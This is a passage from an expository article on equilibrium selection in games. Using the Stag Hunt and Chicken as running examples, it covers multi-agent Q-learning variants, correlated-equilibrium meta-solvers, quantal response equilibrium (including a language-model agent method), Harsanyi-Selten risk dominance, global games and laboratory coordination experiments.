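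Suppose Ann must first decide whether she and Bob go to the forest, where they will play the Stag Hunt, or stay at home, where each gets 3.5. Ignoring the discount, the forest is worth 4 to her if the solver returns the stag equilibrium and 3 if it returns either of the others. The equilibrium the solver returns for the Stag Hunt therefore also determines whether they go.

Hu and Wellman published a first convergence proof in 1998. Bowling's *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave a counterexample to its central lemma and proposed stronger assumptions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) states that the method needs either a global optimum in every stage game that arises during learning or a saddle point in every one. A global optimum is a joint strategy that gives each player their highest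 possible payoff in that game. A saddle point is an equilibrium in which one player's deviation never hurts the others.

All the global optima of a game give a player the same payoff, and so do all its saddle points. The estimates therefore don't depend on which one the solver returns, as long as all the agents look for the same kind. The proof avoids the selection problem by excluding the games in which the choice would change the estimates. The condition is very restrictive because it applies to every estimated game along the way as well as to the true one. Shoham and colleagues found it hard to think of natural cases beyond zero-sum games and games where all players share one payoff.

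Hu and Wellman's experiments suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary. They ran the algorithm on two games in which a pair of players moves around a grid, and the stage games in both violated the condition. Learning always converged in the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. Two games are not much evidence, but learning failed only in the game where the solver had to choose among different sets of equilibrium values.

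Agents with correct values can still fail to coordinate. In the lever game described earlier, matching on any of the nine better levers is a global optimum, so correct values don't determine which of the nine to pull. Shoham and colleagues note that such players would need an oracle to coordinate them, and say that assuming one "merely sweeps the problem under the rug."

### Friend-or-Foe Q in the Stag Hunt

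Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, split the method in two, with one algorithm for each half of the condition. Friend-Q values a state at the highest payoff the player could get from any joint action, as if the others will help. Foe-Q values it at the most the player can guarantee against an opponent trying to do harm. For the first of two players, with possible actions $A_1$ and $A_2$, the rules are

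$$\text{Friend: } V_1(s) = \max_{a_1,\,a_2} Q_1(s,a_1,a_2), \qquad \text{Foe: } V_1(s) = \max_{p}\,\min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} p(a_1)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where *p* is a mixed strategy over $A_1$. Neither rule has to search for an equilibrium, so neither can find several values.

The Stag Hunt meets both parts of the condition. Its global optimum is for both to hunt stag, and both hunting hare is a saddle point, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Friend-Q values the game at 4 and hunts stag. Foe-Q maximizes its guaranteed payoff, which falls below 3 with any chance of hunting stag, so it hunts hare. The designer's label for the other player therefore selects the equilibrium. If Ann's designer writes "friend" and Bob's writes "foe", Ann hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

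### Correlated equilibrium and the game of Chicken

Two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite sides, and each can yield or drive on. Greenwald uses these payoffs for the game, which is known as Chicken:

| | Yield | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Drive on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has no global optimum, because each player does best when only the other yields. It also has no saddle point. In two of its three Nash equilibria, exactly one player yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and receives an average payoff of 4.67.

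A traffic light could do better. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution *μ* over joint actions that works as follows. A mediator draws a joint action from *μ* and privately tells each player their own part. The players know *μ* but don't see one another's recommendations. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying any recommendation while the others obey theirs:

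$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

for every player *i*, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' recommendations are independent. Any average of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so games usually have infinitely many. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to satisfy, players must only prefer obeying to any fixed action chosen before they hear their recommendation.

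In Chicken, suppose the mediator tells both players to yield half the time, only the row player to yield a quarter of the time, and only the column player to yield the remaining quarter. A player told to drive on knows that the other will yield, and obeys. A player told to yield infers that the other was told the same with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Yielding then gives an average payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67, and driving on gives 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, so the player has no reason to disobey. Each player averages 5.25 overall. If the mediator recommended mutual yielding more than half the time, at least one player would gain by driving on when told to yield.

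Correlated-Q, which Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced in 2003, values each state by a correlated equilibrium of its stage game. As there are so many, they offered several rules for choosing one:

| Rule | What it maximizes | Payoffs in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Egalitarian | The lower payoff | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Republican | The higher payoff | 7, 2 or 2, 7 |
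| Libertarian | Each player's own payoff, separately | 0, 0 |

The first two rules select the distribution just described. The republican rule gives one player 7 but doesn't specify which, so it still needs a tie-breaker. Under the libertarian rule, each player picks their own favourite equilibrium and plays their part of it, so both drive on and crash. Two Friend-Q players would also crash, each expecting 7. Two Foe-Q players would both yield, which is not an equilibrium, and get 6 each, although each expected only 2.

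The equilibrium that the utilitarian rule selects depends on the units in which the modeller writes the payoffs. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by ten doesn't change how either player should respond to the other, but the sum of payoffs is now highest when the row player drives on and the column player yields. The rule therefore selects this outcome, the row player's favourite, every time instead of the even arrangement.

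The players also need the mediator. Albrecht and colleagues describe a version without one, in which each agent independently draws a joint action from the chosen distribution and plays its own part of it. In Chicken, each player would then yield independently with probability 3/4. They would crash one time in sixteen and average 5.06 instead of 5.25. They would no longer be in equilibrium, because driving on against such an opponent gives an expected payoff of 5.25, while yielding gives only 5. Shoham and colleagues saw no reason to think agents would have access to the signal the computed equilibrium requires.

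In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved that some variants of the algorithm converge in zero-sum games and in games with a common payoff. For other games, a good selection rule may not be enough. Greenwald discusses an example, as do Albrecht and colleagues, in which Ann moves in one state and Bob in the other, and whoever moves can keep the turn or pass it. In the only equilibrium where their choices depend just on the current state, Ann passes with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 5/12. At these probabilities, both of a player's actions are worth 4 to that player, so a solver can't recover the 2/3 from the action values in Ann's state. Greenwald reports that in games of this kind, value iteration, the planning counterpart of Q-learning, ends up cycling through several policies under any natural selection rule.

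### Meta-solvers for populations of policies

For large games, researchers often build up a population of strategies one at a time. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller et al., 2021) extends one such method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). PSRO starts with one policy per player. In each round, it measures how the existing policies do against one another and records the results in a payoff table called the meta-game. A meta-solver takes this table and returns a probability distribution over the policies. A training routine, called the oracle, then finds each player's best response to that distribution and adds it to the population. The process stops when no player has a better response. In the extension, JPSRO, the meta-solver returns a joint distribution, so it can use correlated equilibria.

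The meta-solver can select only among policies that training has already produced. If both hunters in the Stag Hunt start with hare, each one's best response is also hare, so the method stops there whichever meta-solver is used. The same happens if both start with stag. If Ann starts with stag and Bob with hare, each one's best response is the action the other started with. Adding these responses turns the meta-game into the full Stag Hunt, and the meta-solver's rule determines the outcome only from that point.

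Marris and colleagues want a rule that always selects one equilibrium, so they choose the correlated equilibrium with the highest Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_a \mu(a)^2$, which is greatest when all joint actions are equally likely. The impurity is strictly concave and the set of correlated equilibria is convex, so exactly one equilibrium maximizes it. An older rule maximizes Shannon entropy, $-\sum_a \mu(a)\log\mu(a)$, which also favours spread-out distributions, but the resulting equilibrium is harder to compute. Unlike the utilitarian rule, the Gini rule selects the same equilibrium when a modeller rescales one player's payoffs.

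A unique solution can still be bad for the players. In the Stag Hunt, the Gini rule recommends stag to both hunters 15 times in 36, hare to both 11 times, and different actions 10 times. Each hunter averages 3, the same as from always hunting hare. In Chicken, the drivers crash about 15 percent of the time under the Gini rule and average 4.24 each. Under maximum entropy they average 4.22. Both averages are below the mixed Nash equilibrium payoff.

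The rule has a different justification in training. Spreading probability over many policies forces each new policy to cope with all of them. This worked well in Marris and colleagues' experiments, including one on a trading game with a common payoff, where agents easily get stuck at a poor equilibrium. All the meta-solvers that computed an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, including the Gini one, reached the best possible total in that game, while the usual PSRO meta-solvers did not. So a rule that selects a poor outcome in a two-by-two game can still help a population find a good one in a larger game.

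Marris and colleagues acknowledge that separate agents would still have to agree on an equilibrium and then, if it is correlated, follow signals from a shared correlation device during play. The Gini rule settles which equilibrium to use only if all the agents have adopted it.

### One planner for two players

In a common-payoff game, all the players receive the same payoff in every outcome. An assistance game is a common-payoff game between a person and one or more robots. The shared payoff is the person's, but the robots don't know at first what she wants and have to learn it, for example by watching her. Researchers usually solve the game for the best joint policy, as if one planner chose every player's policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) point out in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium.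 If one player could gain by deviating, the common payoff would rise, so the policy would not have been the best.

Even though everyone wants the same thing, there can be more than one equilibrium to select from. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and can tell the robot which only by putting her cup on the left or right of a tray. If left means tea and right means coffee, she always gets what she wants. The opposite code works equally well, so there are two best joint policies. A planner who writes both parts can choose either. In practice, the designer programs only the robot, and a person who uses the other code will get the wrong drink every time.

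Solving for the best joint policy therefore assumes that the person knows which policy the planner chose and follows her part of it exactly. Shoham and colleagues observe that equilibrium analysis has no role when a central designer controls all the agents, because none of them is free to deviate. Solving an assistance game this way treats the person as one of the controlled agents. A robot could instead start out uncertain about the code and learn it from her reactions, but its designer would then need a model of how people really behave, which the joint optimum doesn't provide.

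Emmons and colleagues study games in which some players must use the same strategy, as robots do if they run the same program. In one example, two self-driving taxis each choose between a group of people who need to go home and a group who need to go to work. Serving both groups is worth 2, and sending both taxis to the same group is worth 1. Both of the best joint policies send one taxi to each group, but identical taxis with no way to tell themselves apart can't follow either policy. If each chooses the work group with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at *p* = 1/2.

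This coin toss is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither taxi can improve the result while the other is tossing a fair coin. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this for common-payoff games. A strategy is locally optimal among symmetric ones if no small change made by all the matching players together would help. Any such strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no single player can improve the result by deviating, however large the deviation. The theorem is useful because learning methods usually find only local optima.

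Symmetry can make the selection easier. Suppose ten robots get 1 if all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. A planner who can assign roles would send one robot to *b*. Identical robots that try this do best by choosing *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, but exactly one chooses *b* only about 39 percent of the time. So the best symmetric policy is for all of them to choose *a*.

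But symmetry does not always single out one policy. If each group of passengers is so large that it needs both taxis, sending both home and sending both to work are equally good symmetric policies. The equilibria that symmetry selects can also be unstable. If Auto leans slightly towards work and Mobile slightly towards home, their payoff rises above 1.5, so learning that lets the two taxis differ will tend to move away from the coin toss. Emmons and colleagues show that in a broad class of games, this instability occurs exactly when the symmetric optimum involves randomizing. In an assistance game, the person and the robot normally have different actions and information, so a symmetry requirement can coordinate several identical robots with one another, but none of them can learn from it which code the person uses.

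Choosing a policy for a single agent can also become an equilibrium selection problem. A policy gives an action for every observation the agent might make. Suppose the agent may see a red or a green light, and its payoff also depends on what it would have done on seeing the other colour, perhaps because someone simulates it. We can treat the agent seeing red and the agent seeing green as two players with the same goal. Suppose the policy is worth 4 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare, and 1.5 if only one hunts hare, since they then share a single hare. Hunting stag on both colours is the best policy, but hunting hare on both is also an equilibrium, because changing the response to just one colour lowers the payoff from 3 to 1.5.

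An agent that compares whole policies will choose stag, while one that improves its response to one observation at a time can get stuck at hare. But comparing whole policies quickly becomes impractical as the number of observations grows. If the agent's response to each observation sets one variable in a long logical formula, and the payoff is the number of true clauses, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best policy. A model in which the agent follows the optimal policy therefore assumes that this problem has been solved.

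### Uniqueness through noisy choice

Another way to get a single answer is to change the solution concept so that players respond to payoffs gradually. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but never with certainty. In the usual logit form, player *i* takes action *a* with probability

$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{\,u_i(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{\,u_i(b)/\tau}},$$

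where $u_i(a)$ is the action's expected payoff given how the others choose. The temperature *τ* controls the noise. At a very high temperature, players choose almost evenly among their actions, and near zero they almost always take the best one. The same formula describes players who maximize their payoff plus *τ* times the entropy of their own strategy. The entropy term is a regularizer, an addition to the objective that makes the problem easier to solve.

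In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to groups of language-model agents, which often fail to beat a single strong model that makes several attempts and keeps the best. Xie and colleagues attribute much of this failure to a lack of equilibrium selection. Designers specify what information the agents share but not which convention they should follow, so one agent may divide up the task while another expects a debate. *DICE* models the system as a game with a public record, such as a shared chat, and private histories, such as each agent's notes.

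They also calculate how much agents can lose when the choice of equilibrium stays unsettled. If one equilibrium is worth $\Delta$ less than another and the agents play the worse one with probability at least *p* in each round, the expected loss grows by at least $p\Delta$ a round. With a gap of 0.1 and a probability of one in five, the expected loss is at least 20 after a thousand rounds, even if the agents are in equilibrium every time. The calculation assumes that the agents keep returning to the worse equilibrium, so it doesn't show how common this instability is.

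Their remedy is a quantal response equilibrium in which the temperature can differ between agents and situations. It is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a number $L_c$, which measures how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another's choices. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' terms in the formula cancel and $L_c$ is zero, which contradicts Xie and colleagues' description of a game with $L_c = 0$ as fully cooperative. $L_c$ is positive in a game that pays both players 1 for matching, so the games with a coordination problem are the ones that need a high temperature to guarantee uniqueness.

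DICE has two versions. DICE-PC leaves the language models unchanged and learns which of a limited set of prompt adjustments to give each agent. DICE-FT fine-tunes a small part of the models' parameters. Xie and colleagues tested both on eleven benchmarks in four domains. On the six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC beat other prompt-based methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and DICE-FT beat other fine-tuning methods by 8.5. These gains are evidence that the methods work, but not that uniqueness is the reason. Xie and colleagues say their condition can be too conservative at the scale of language models and treat it mainly as a design principle.

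The Stag Hunt shows what the regularizer does to the choice between equilibria. Let *s* be the probability that each hunter goes for stag. The payoff advantage of stag over hare is 4*s* − 3, so in a quantal response equilibrium

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(3-4s)/\tau}}.$$

Solving this at different temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Equilibrium probabilities of hunting stag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
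| 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | Almost 0, 0.83 and 0.99 |

Above a temperature of about 0.28, there is only one equilibrium, in which the hunters choose hare more often than stag. The noise makes each hunter too unreliable a partner for hunting stag. At a temperature of 2, the hunters' average payoff is 2.47, less than if both had hunted hare. Below 0.28, all three equilibria are present again, slightly altered by the noise.

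Xie and colleagues also prove that their equilibria approach ordinary ones as the temperatures fall to zero. In the Stag Hunt, however, there is more than one equilibrium before the temperatures reach zero, so the limit depends on which one is followed. Slowly cooling from a high temperature leads to hare, but cooling from 0.2, starting near stag, leads to stag.

The designer therefore still influences which equilibrium is selected, through the temperature, the cooling schedule and the list of actions. The list matters because the entropy term favours giving every action on it equal probability. If a designer lists hunting stag as twenty separate actions, each worded differently, and hunting hare as one, the equilibrium at a temperature of 1 is still unique, but the hunters choose stag 98 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent when stag is listed once.

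This still improves on an instruction to play some Nash equilibrium. Two designers who use the same payoffs, temperature and list of actions can compute the same unique equilibrium without further contact, and a reader can change any of these inputs to see how the equilibrium changes. In DICE-PC, the actions are the prompt adjustments that the system may use, so whoever lists them helps choose the convention.

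## Theories that select an equilibrium from the payoffs

Game theorists have also tried to find a principle that selects one equilibrium from the payoffs alone. Such a principle would let two designers who had never met expect the same outcome from the same payoff table. Theorists have proposed several, but not all of them select the same equilibrium in the Stag Hunt.

### What refinements leave in place

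A refinement is a solution concept that keeps only the Nash equilibria that pass an extra test. Trembling-hand perfection, described earlier, tests whether an equilibrium survives a small chance of mistakes. It never removes a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating alone, because a small enough chance of a mistake can't outweigh that loss.

Both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt are strict, so both survive the refinement. In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) notes that other traditional refinements have the same limitation. They take the players' expectations as given and test whether any player would want to deviate, so they can't explain where the expectations came from.

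The confidence threshold of 3/4 distinguishes the two equilibria because hunting hare remains the best choice under much more doubt about the other hunter than hunting stag does. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't capture this difference because it involves only tiny probabilities of a mistake.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out to assign a single equilibrium to every game in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They relied mainly on two criteria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance instead compares what the players would lose by deviating alone. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, *E* risk-dominates *F* if

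$$\big[u_1(E)-u_1(E^{1})\big]\big[u_2(E)-u_2(E^{2})\big] > \big[u_1(F)-u_1(F^{1})\big]\big[u_2(F)-u_2(F^{2})\big],$$

where $E^{i}$ is the outcome when only player *i* deviates from *E*. In the Stag Hunt, the product for stag is (4 − 3)(4 − 3) = 1 and the product for hare is (3 − 0)(3 − 0) = 9. Stag is payoff-dominant and hare is risk-dominant.

In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. In the Stag Hunt, that action is hunting hare.

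Risk dominance doesn't depend on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten, whereas the same change altered which correlated equilibrium the utilitarian rule selected. It also doesn't depend on anything a player receives regardless of their own action. Suppose each hunter gets a bonus of 5 whenever the other one hunts hare. Hunting hare together now gives each hunter 8 and is payoff-dominant, although neither hunter's reasons for choosing one action over the other have changed. The losses from deviating are still 1 and 3, so hare is risk-dominant with or without the bonus.

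Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so their theory selects stag. Harsanyi later changed his mind, and *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) uses risk dominance instead, which selects hare. The new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one.

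In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that payoff dominance may not be justified even when players can talk and agree on the better equilibrium, because the agreement may tell them nothing about what the other will do. Suppose that a hare hunter gets 3.5 when the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares, and 3 when both hunt hare. Whatever Ann plans to do, she wants Bob to hunt stag, because that raises her payoff from 0 to 4 if she hunts stag and from 3 to 3.5 if she hunts hare. She would therefore tell him that she will hunt stag in either case, so her saying it gives him no new reason to expect her to do it, even though hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium.

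The argument doesn't apply to the original payoffs, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does and so gains nothing by misleading them. Experiments suggest that this distinction matters to people. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) surveys laboratory work on coordination, including a study by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which the safe choice paid 800 and the risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and 0 if only one did. Pairs often missed the better equilibrium when they couldn't communicate, but two-way messages eliminated the problem. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton compared this game with one where the safe choice paid 900 against a risky partner and 700 against a safe one. Devetag and Ortmann read the results as support for Aumann.

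### The tracing procedure and its cost

The product formula covers only two-by-two games. For larger ones, Harsanyi and Selten used the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi had introduced in 1975. Each player starts with a prior, a rough guess about what the others will do, and gradually replaces it with predictions of how they would actually respond. Formally, the players pass through a series of games

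$$G_t = (1-t)\,G_0 + t\,G, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where *G* is the real game and $G_0$ pays each player as if the others were acting according to the prior. The procedure follows an equilibrium from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, and in almost all games this path leads to a single equilibrium.

In the Stag Hunt with a prior of one half for each action, stag is worth 2 and hare 3 in $G_0$, so both hunters start with hare. At stage *t*, a hunter whose partner goes for hare gets 2(1 − *t*) from stag and 3 from hare. Hare is worth more at every stage, so the procedure selects it. If the prior probability of stag is 80 percent instead, stag starts at 3.2 and rises to 4, which is always above hare's 3, so the procedure selects stag.

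The prior therefore determines the result, and the theory has to prescribe which prior to use. Crawford describes each player as running the same full simulation independently. If Ann used the 80 percent prior for both hunters and Bob used the even prior, Ann would conclude that both will hunt stag, while Bob would conclude that both will hunt hare.

Computing the answer is easy here but can be extremely hard in larger games. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding the equilibrium the procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players and a starting game in which each has an obviously best action. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

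Finding even one Nash equilibrium is thought to be hard, but a proposed equilibrium is easy to check by trying each player's alternatives. Checking that it is also the selected equilibrium means showing that it lies at the end of the path that began at the prior, and nobody knows a general shortcut for this. Goldberg and colleagues base their proof on a huge network of one-way lines. Finding an equilibrium corresponds to finding the end of some line, and finding the selected equilibrium to finding the other end of one particular line.

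They also show that the path may double back, so that *t* has to fall before it can rise again, and that in the worst case the path reverses exponentially many times. These reversals undermine the idea that players steadily replace their guesses with better predictions. If players only increased *t*, the equilibrium they were following would disappear at a reversal.

The same paper proves that it is also PSPACE-complete to find any of the equilibria that the Lemke-Howson algorithm, a classic method for solving two-player games, could return. So the difficulty isn't peculiar to Harsanyi and Selten's philosophy of rational choice.

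A model whose agents always play the tracing equilibrium thus assumes more computing power than a model whose agents only have to find some equilibrium. That is harmless if the agents are already assumed to have unlimited computing power. It may also be harmless in small or simply structured games, since the theorem concerns the worst case. Realistic agents in complicated games would have to stop early or use a faster method, and two agents that took different shortcuts could arrive at different equilibria. Neither could easily tell which of them, if either, had found the tracing equilibrium.

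### Global games

Harsanyi and Selten made risk dominance a criterion in their theory. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) derives risk dominance from the players' uncertainty about the payoffs. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player observes them with a small error.

Let the hare be worth *x*, drawn from a range that extends below 0 and above 4. The stag is still worth 4 to each of two hunters who hunt it together and nothing to one who hunts it alone. Each hunter sees *x* plus a small error, independent of the other's. A hunter who sees a value clearly above 4 takes the hare, and one who sees a value clearly below 0 hunts the stag, whatever the other does. If the errors are small compared with the range of *x*, a hunter considers the other about equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower value.

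Suppose the hunters have worked out that anyone who sees more than *k* will hunt hare, starting with *k* = 4. A hunter who sees exactly *k* thinks there is at least an even chance that the other saw more and will hunt hare. Stag is then worth at most 2 on average, while hare is worth about *k*. As long as *k* is above 2, hare is strictly better at *k* and slightly below it, so the hunters can lower *k* and repeat the argument until *k* reaches 2.

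The argument also works from the other end. If anyone who sees less than *k* will hunt stag, a hunter who sees exactly *k* expects at least 2 from stag. The hunters can therefore raise *k* from 0 to 2. Together, the two arguments imply that a hunter who sees less than 2 hunts stag and one who sees more than 2 hunts hare, but they don't settle what to do at exactly 2. At *x* = 3, both hunters hunt hare.

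The risk-dominant equilibrium also switches at *x* = 2, where the products of the losses, $(4-x)^2$ for stag and $x^2$ for hare, are equal. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that the two criteria agree in all two-by-two games in the limit as the errors shrink to zero.

Tiny errors matter even when both hunters can see that the hare is worth about 3, because its value is never common knowledge. Suppose no error exceeds 0.01. A hunter who sees 3 knows that the other saw at most 3.02, but also knows that someone who saw 3.02 can't rule out a partner who saw 3.04. After fifty such steps, the chain reaches a hunter who saw 4. The elimination argument proceeds along this chain.

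The method extends to larger hunting parties. If a hunt needs all *n* hunters, a hunter whose reading is at the cutoff thinks it is equally likely to have any rank in the group, so the chance that everyone else saw a lower value is 1/*n*. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4/*n*, and play switches at *x* = 4/*n*. Ten hunters would switch to hare once a hare was worth more than 0.4.

### Other doubts select other equilibria

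The result depends on the kind of uncertainty the modeller adds. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extends the result to games with any number of players and actions, provided that players want to choose higher actions when others do. A single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one may depend on the exact distribution of the noise. The paper also gives conditions on the payoffs under which the distribution doesn't matter.

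Even in the Stag Hunt, adding public information can reverse the selection. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, discuss an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the players also see a public forecast. In the hunters' case, with *x* = 3, a sufficiently low forecast of the hare's value makes both hunt stag and a high one makes both hunt hare, even when their private readings are far more accurate than the forecast. Each hunter gives the forecast extra weight because the other has seen it too.

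Weinstein and Yildiz make the point more sharply with Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, which can be adapted to the Stag Hunt. Suppose the hare is equally likely to be worth 3 or 5, and only Ann learns which. If the hare is worth 3, her phone automatically sends Bob a message, his phone confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has an 80 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when a message is lost.

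If Ann learns that the hare is worth 5, she hunts it. If Bob hears nothing, he thinks 5 is the more likely value and hunts hare too. A hunter whose last message got no answer is 5/6 sure that the message was lost rather than the reply, which would mean the other hunter is one step behind. Since a hunter one step behind hunts hare, this hunter does too. By induction, both hunters hunt hare no matter how many messages get through.

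Now suppose the alternative value is −1 instead of 5. Ann hunts stag if she learns that the hare is worth −1, and Bob hunts stag if he hears nothing. A hunter with an unanswered message is again 5/6 sure that the other is one step behind, so expects at least 10/3 from stag, which is more than 3. Everyone therefore hunts stag. If twenty messages get through, the hunters in both versions know that the hare is worth 3, know that the other knows it, and so on for about twenty layers. Someone who could observe only the first twenty layers of their beliefs couldn't tell whether to predict stag or hare.

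The theorem generalizes this construction. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination that common knowledge of rationality allows. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that for any rationalizable action in a finite model, there is another model in which that action is the only rationalizable one and beliefs are almost the same, up to any chosen number of layers. They assume that for each action, some possible payoffs make it best whatever the other players do. A refinement's prediction is therefore robust to small errors about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the refinement wasn't needed. In the Stag Hunt, neither "both hunt stag" nor "both hunt hare" is robust in this sense.

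The problem is worse in repeated games. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz prove a counterpart of the folk theorem in which each of the folk theorem's many payoff combinations becomes the unique prediction under some slight change in the players' beliefs. This holds even if the players with altered beliefs still believe that the payoffs and discount factor are common knowledge.

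Risk dominance keeps an advantage under a stricter definition of a small change. In the e-mail game, the alternative value of the hare had a prior probability of one half. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris counted a model as close only if its prior probabilities were also close, so the hare would almost certainly have been worth 3 from the start. Weinstein and Yildiz note that under this definition some nearby models select the risk-dominant outcome but none selects the other. They answer that many situations had no earlier stage with known probabilities, and that the modeller knows only part of what the players currently believe. A designer who controls how agents receive their information may be able to rule out the awkward cases, but in doing so chooses the equilibrium through the information structure.

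### Minimum-effort experiments

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested what people do in a Stag Hunt with seven levels of effort. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same number is an equilibrium. Each player earns \$1.30 if all choose 7 and \$0.70 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 earns only \$0.10. Payoff dominance selects 7 for groups of any size. Risk dominance selects 1 in large groups but is neutral in pairs, because a player who raises their number by one gains ten cents if the partner does the same and loses ten cents otherwise.

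Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played for ten rounds and learned their group's lowest choice after each round. By Crawford's count, 31 percent of players chose 7 in the first round and only 2 percent chose 1. But the lowest choice was 1 in every group after the third round. The researchers then made effort free, and the players quickly moved towards 7. When effort became costly again for five more rounds, their choices fell back to 1.

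Pairs did much better if they stayed together, and 12 of 14 reached the best equilibrium. In pairs that changed every round, efforts showed little or no trend. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of later studies. By the fifth round, the lowest choices were:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
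|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Payoff dominance can't explain this pattern, because the best equilibrium is the same at every group size. The global-games cutoff of 4/*n* falls as groups grow, which is at least the right direction. Crawford checked Harsanyi and Selten's theory against first-round choices in these two designs and three related ones where payoffs depended on the group's median effort. The theory predicted the most common choice in three of the five designs when payoff dominance was given priority, and in two when it wasn't. Dropping the priority made the theory much better at predicting where large groups ended up, but worse at predicting where they began.

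Weber's own experiment is harder for any theory based on payoffs alone to explain. In groups that started with twelve members, the lowest choice never rose above 1. Other groups started with two people and grew to twelve, adding newcomers who had seen all the earlier results. In several of these groups the lowest choice stayed above 1, and in some it stayed at 7. When newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results, the grown groups also failed to stay above 1. The payoff table at twelve members was the same in all three conditions, so the difference must have come from what the players knew of the group's past.

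Later work has also weakened the impression that people usually end up in the worse equilibrium, and Devetag and Ortmann conclude that this outcome is probably the exception. More rounds, smaller steps between effort levels, and simple messages about intended choices all help people reach the better equilibrium.

Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio ran an experiment that resembles the hunters' global game, except that players knew the payoffs. Groups of eight played 75 Stag Hunts with changing partners. Players each got 1 unit if both made the risky choice, and a player who made it alone got nothing. The safe choice paid an amount between 0 and 1 that changed every round. The researchers shuffled the action labels so that players couldn't rely on them. When the safe choice paid more than half a unit, which makes it risk-dominant, players still made the risky choice 65 percent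 of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 percent in the last ten. In the running example's payoffs, most of them kept hunting stag when the hare was worth more than 2.

People don't reliably choose an equilibrium even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a two-by-two game with such an equilibrium, in which only half of the subjects chose the action that belonged to it.

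## Selection by learning dynamics

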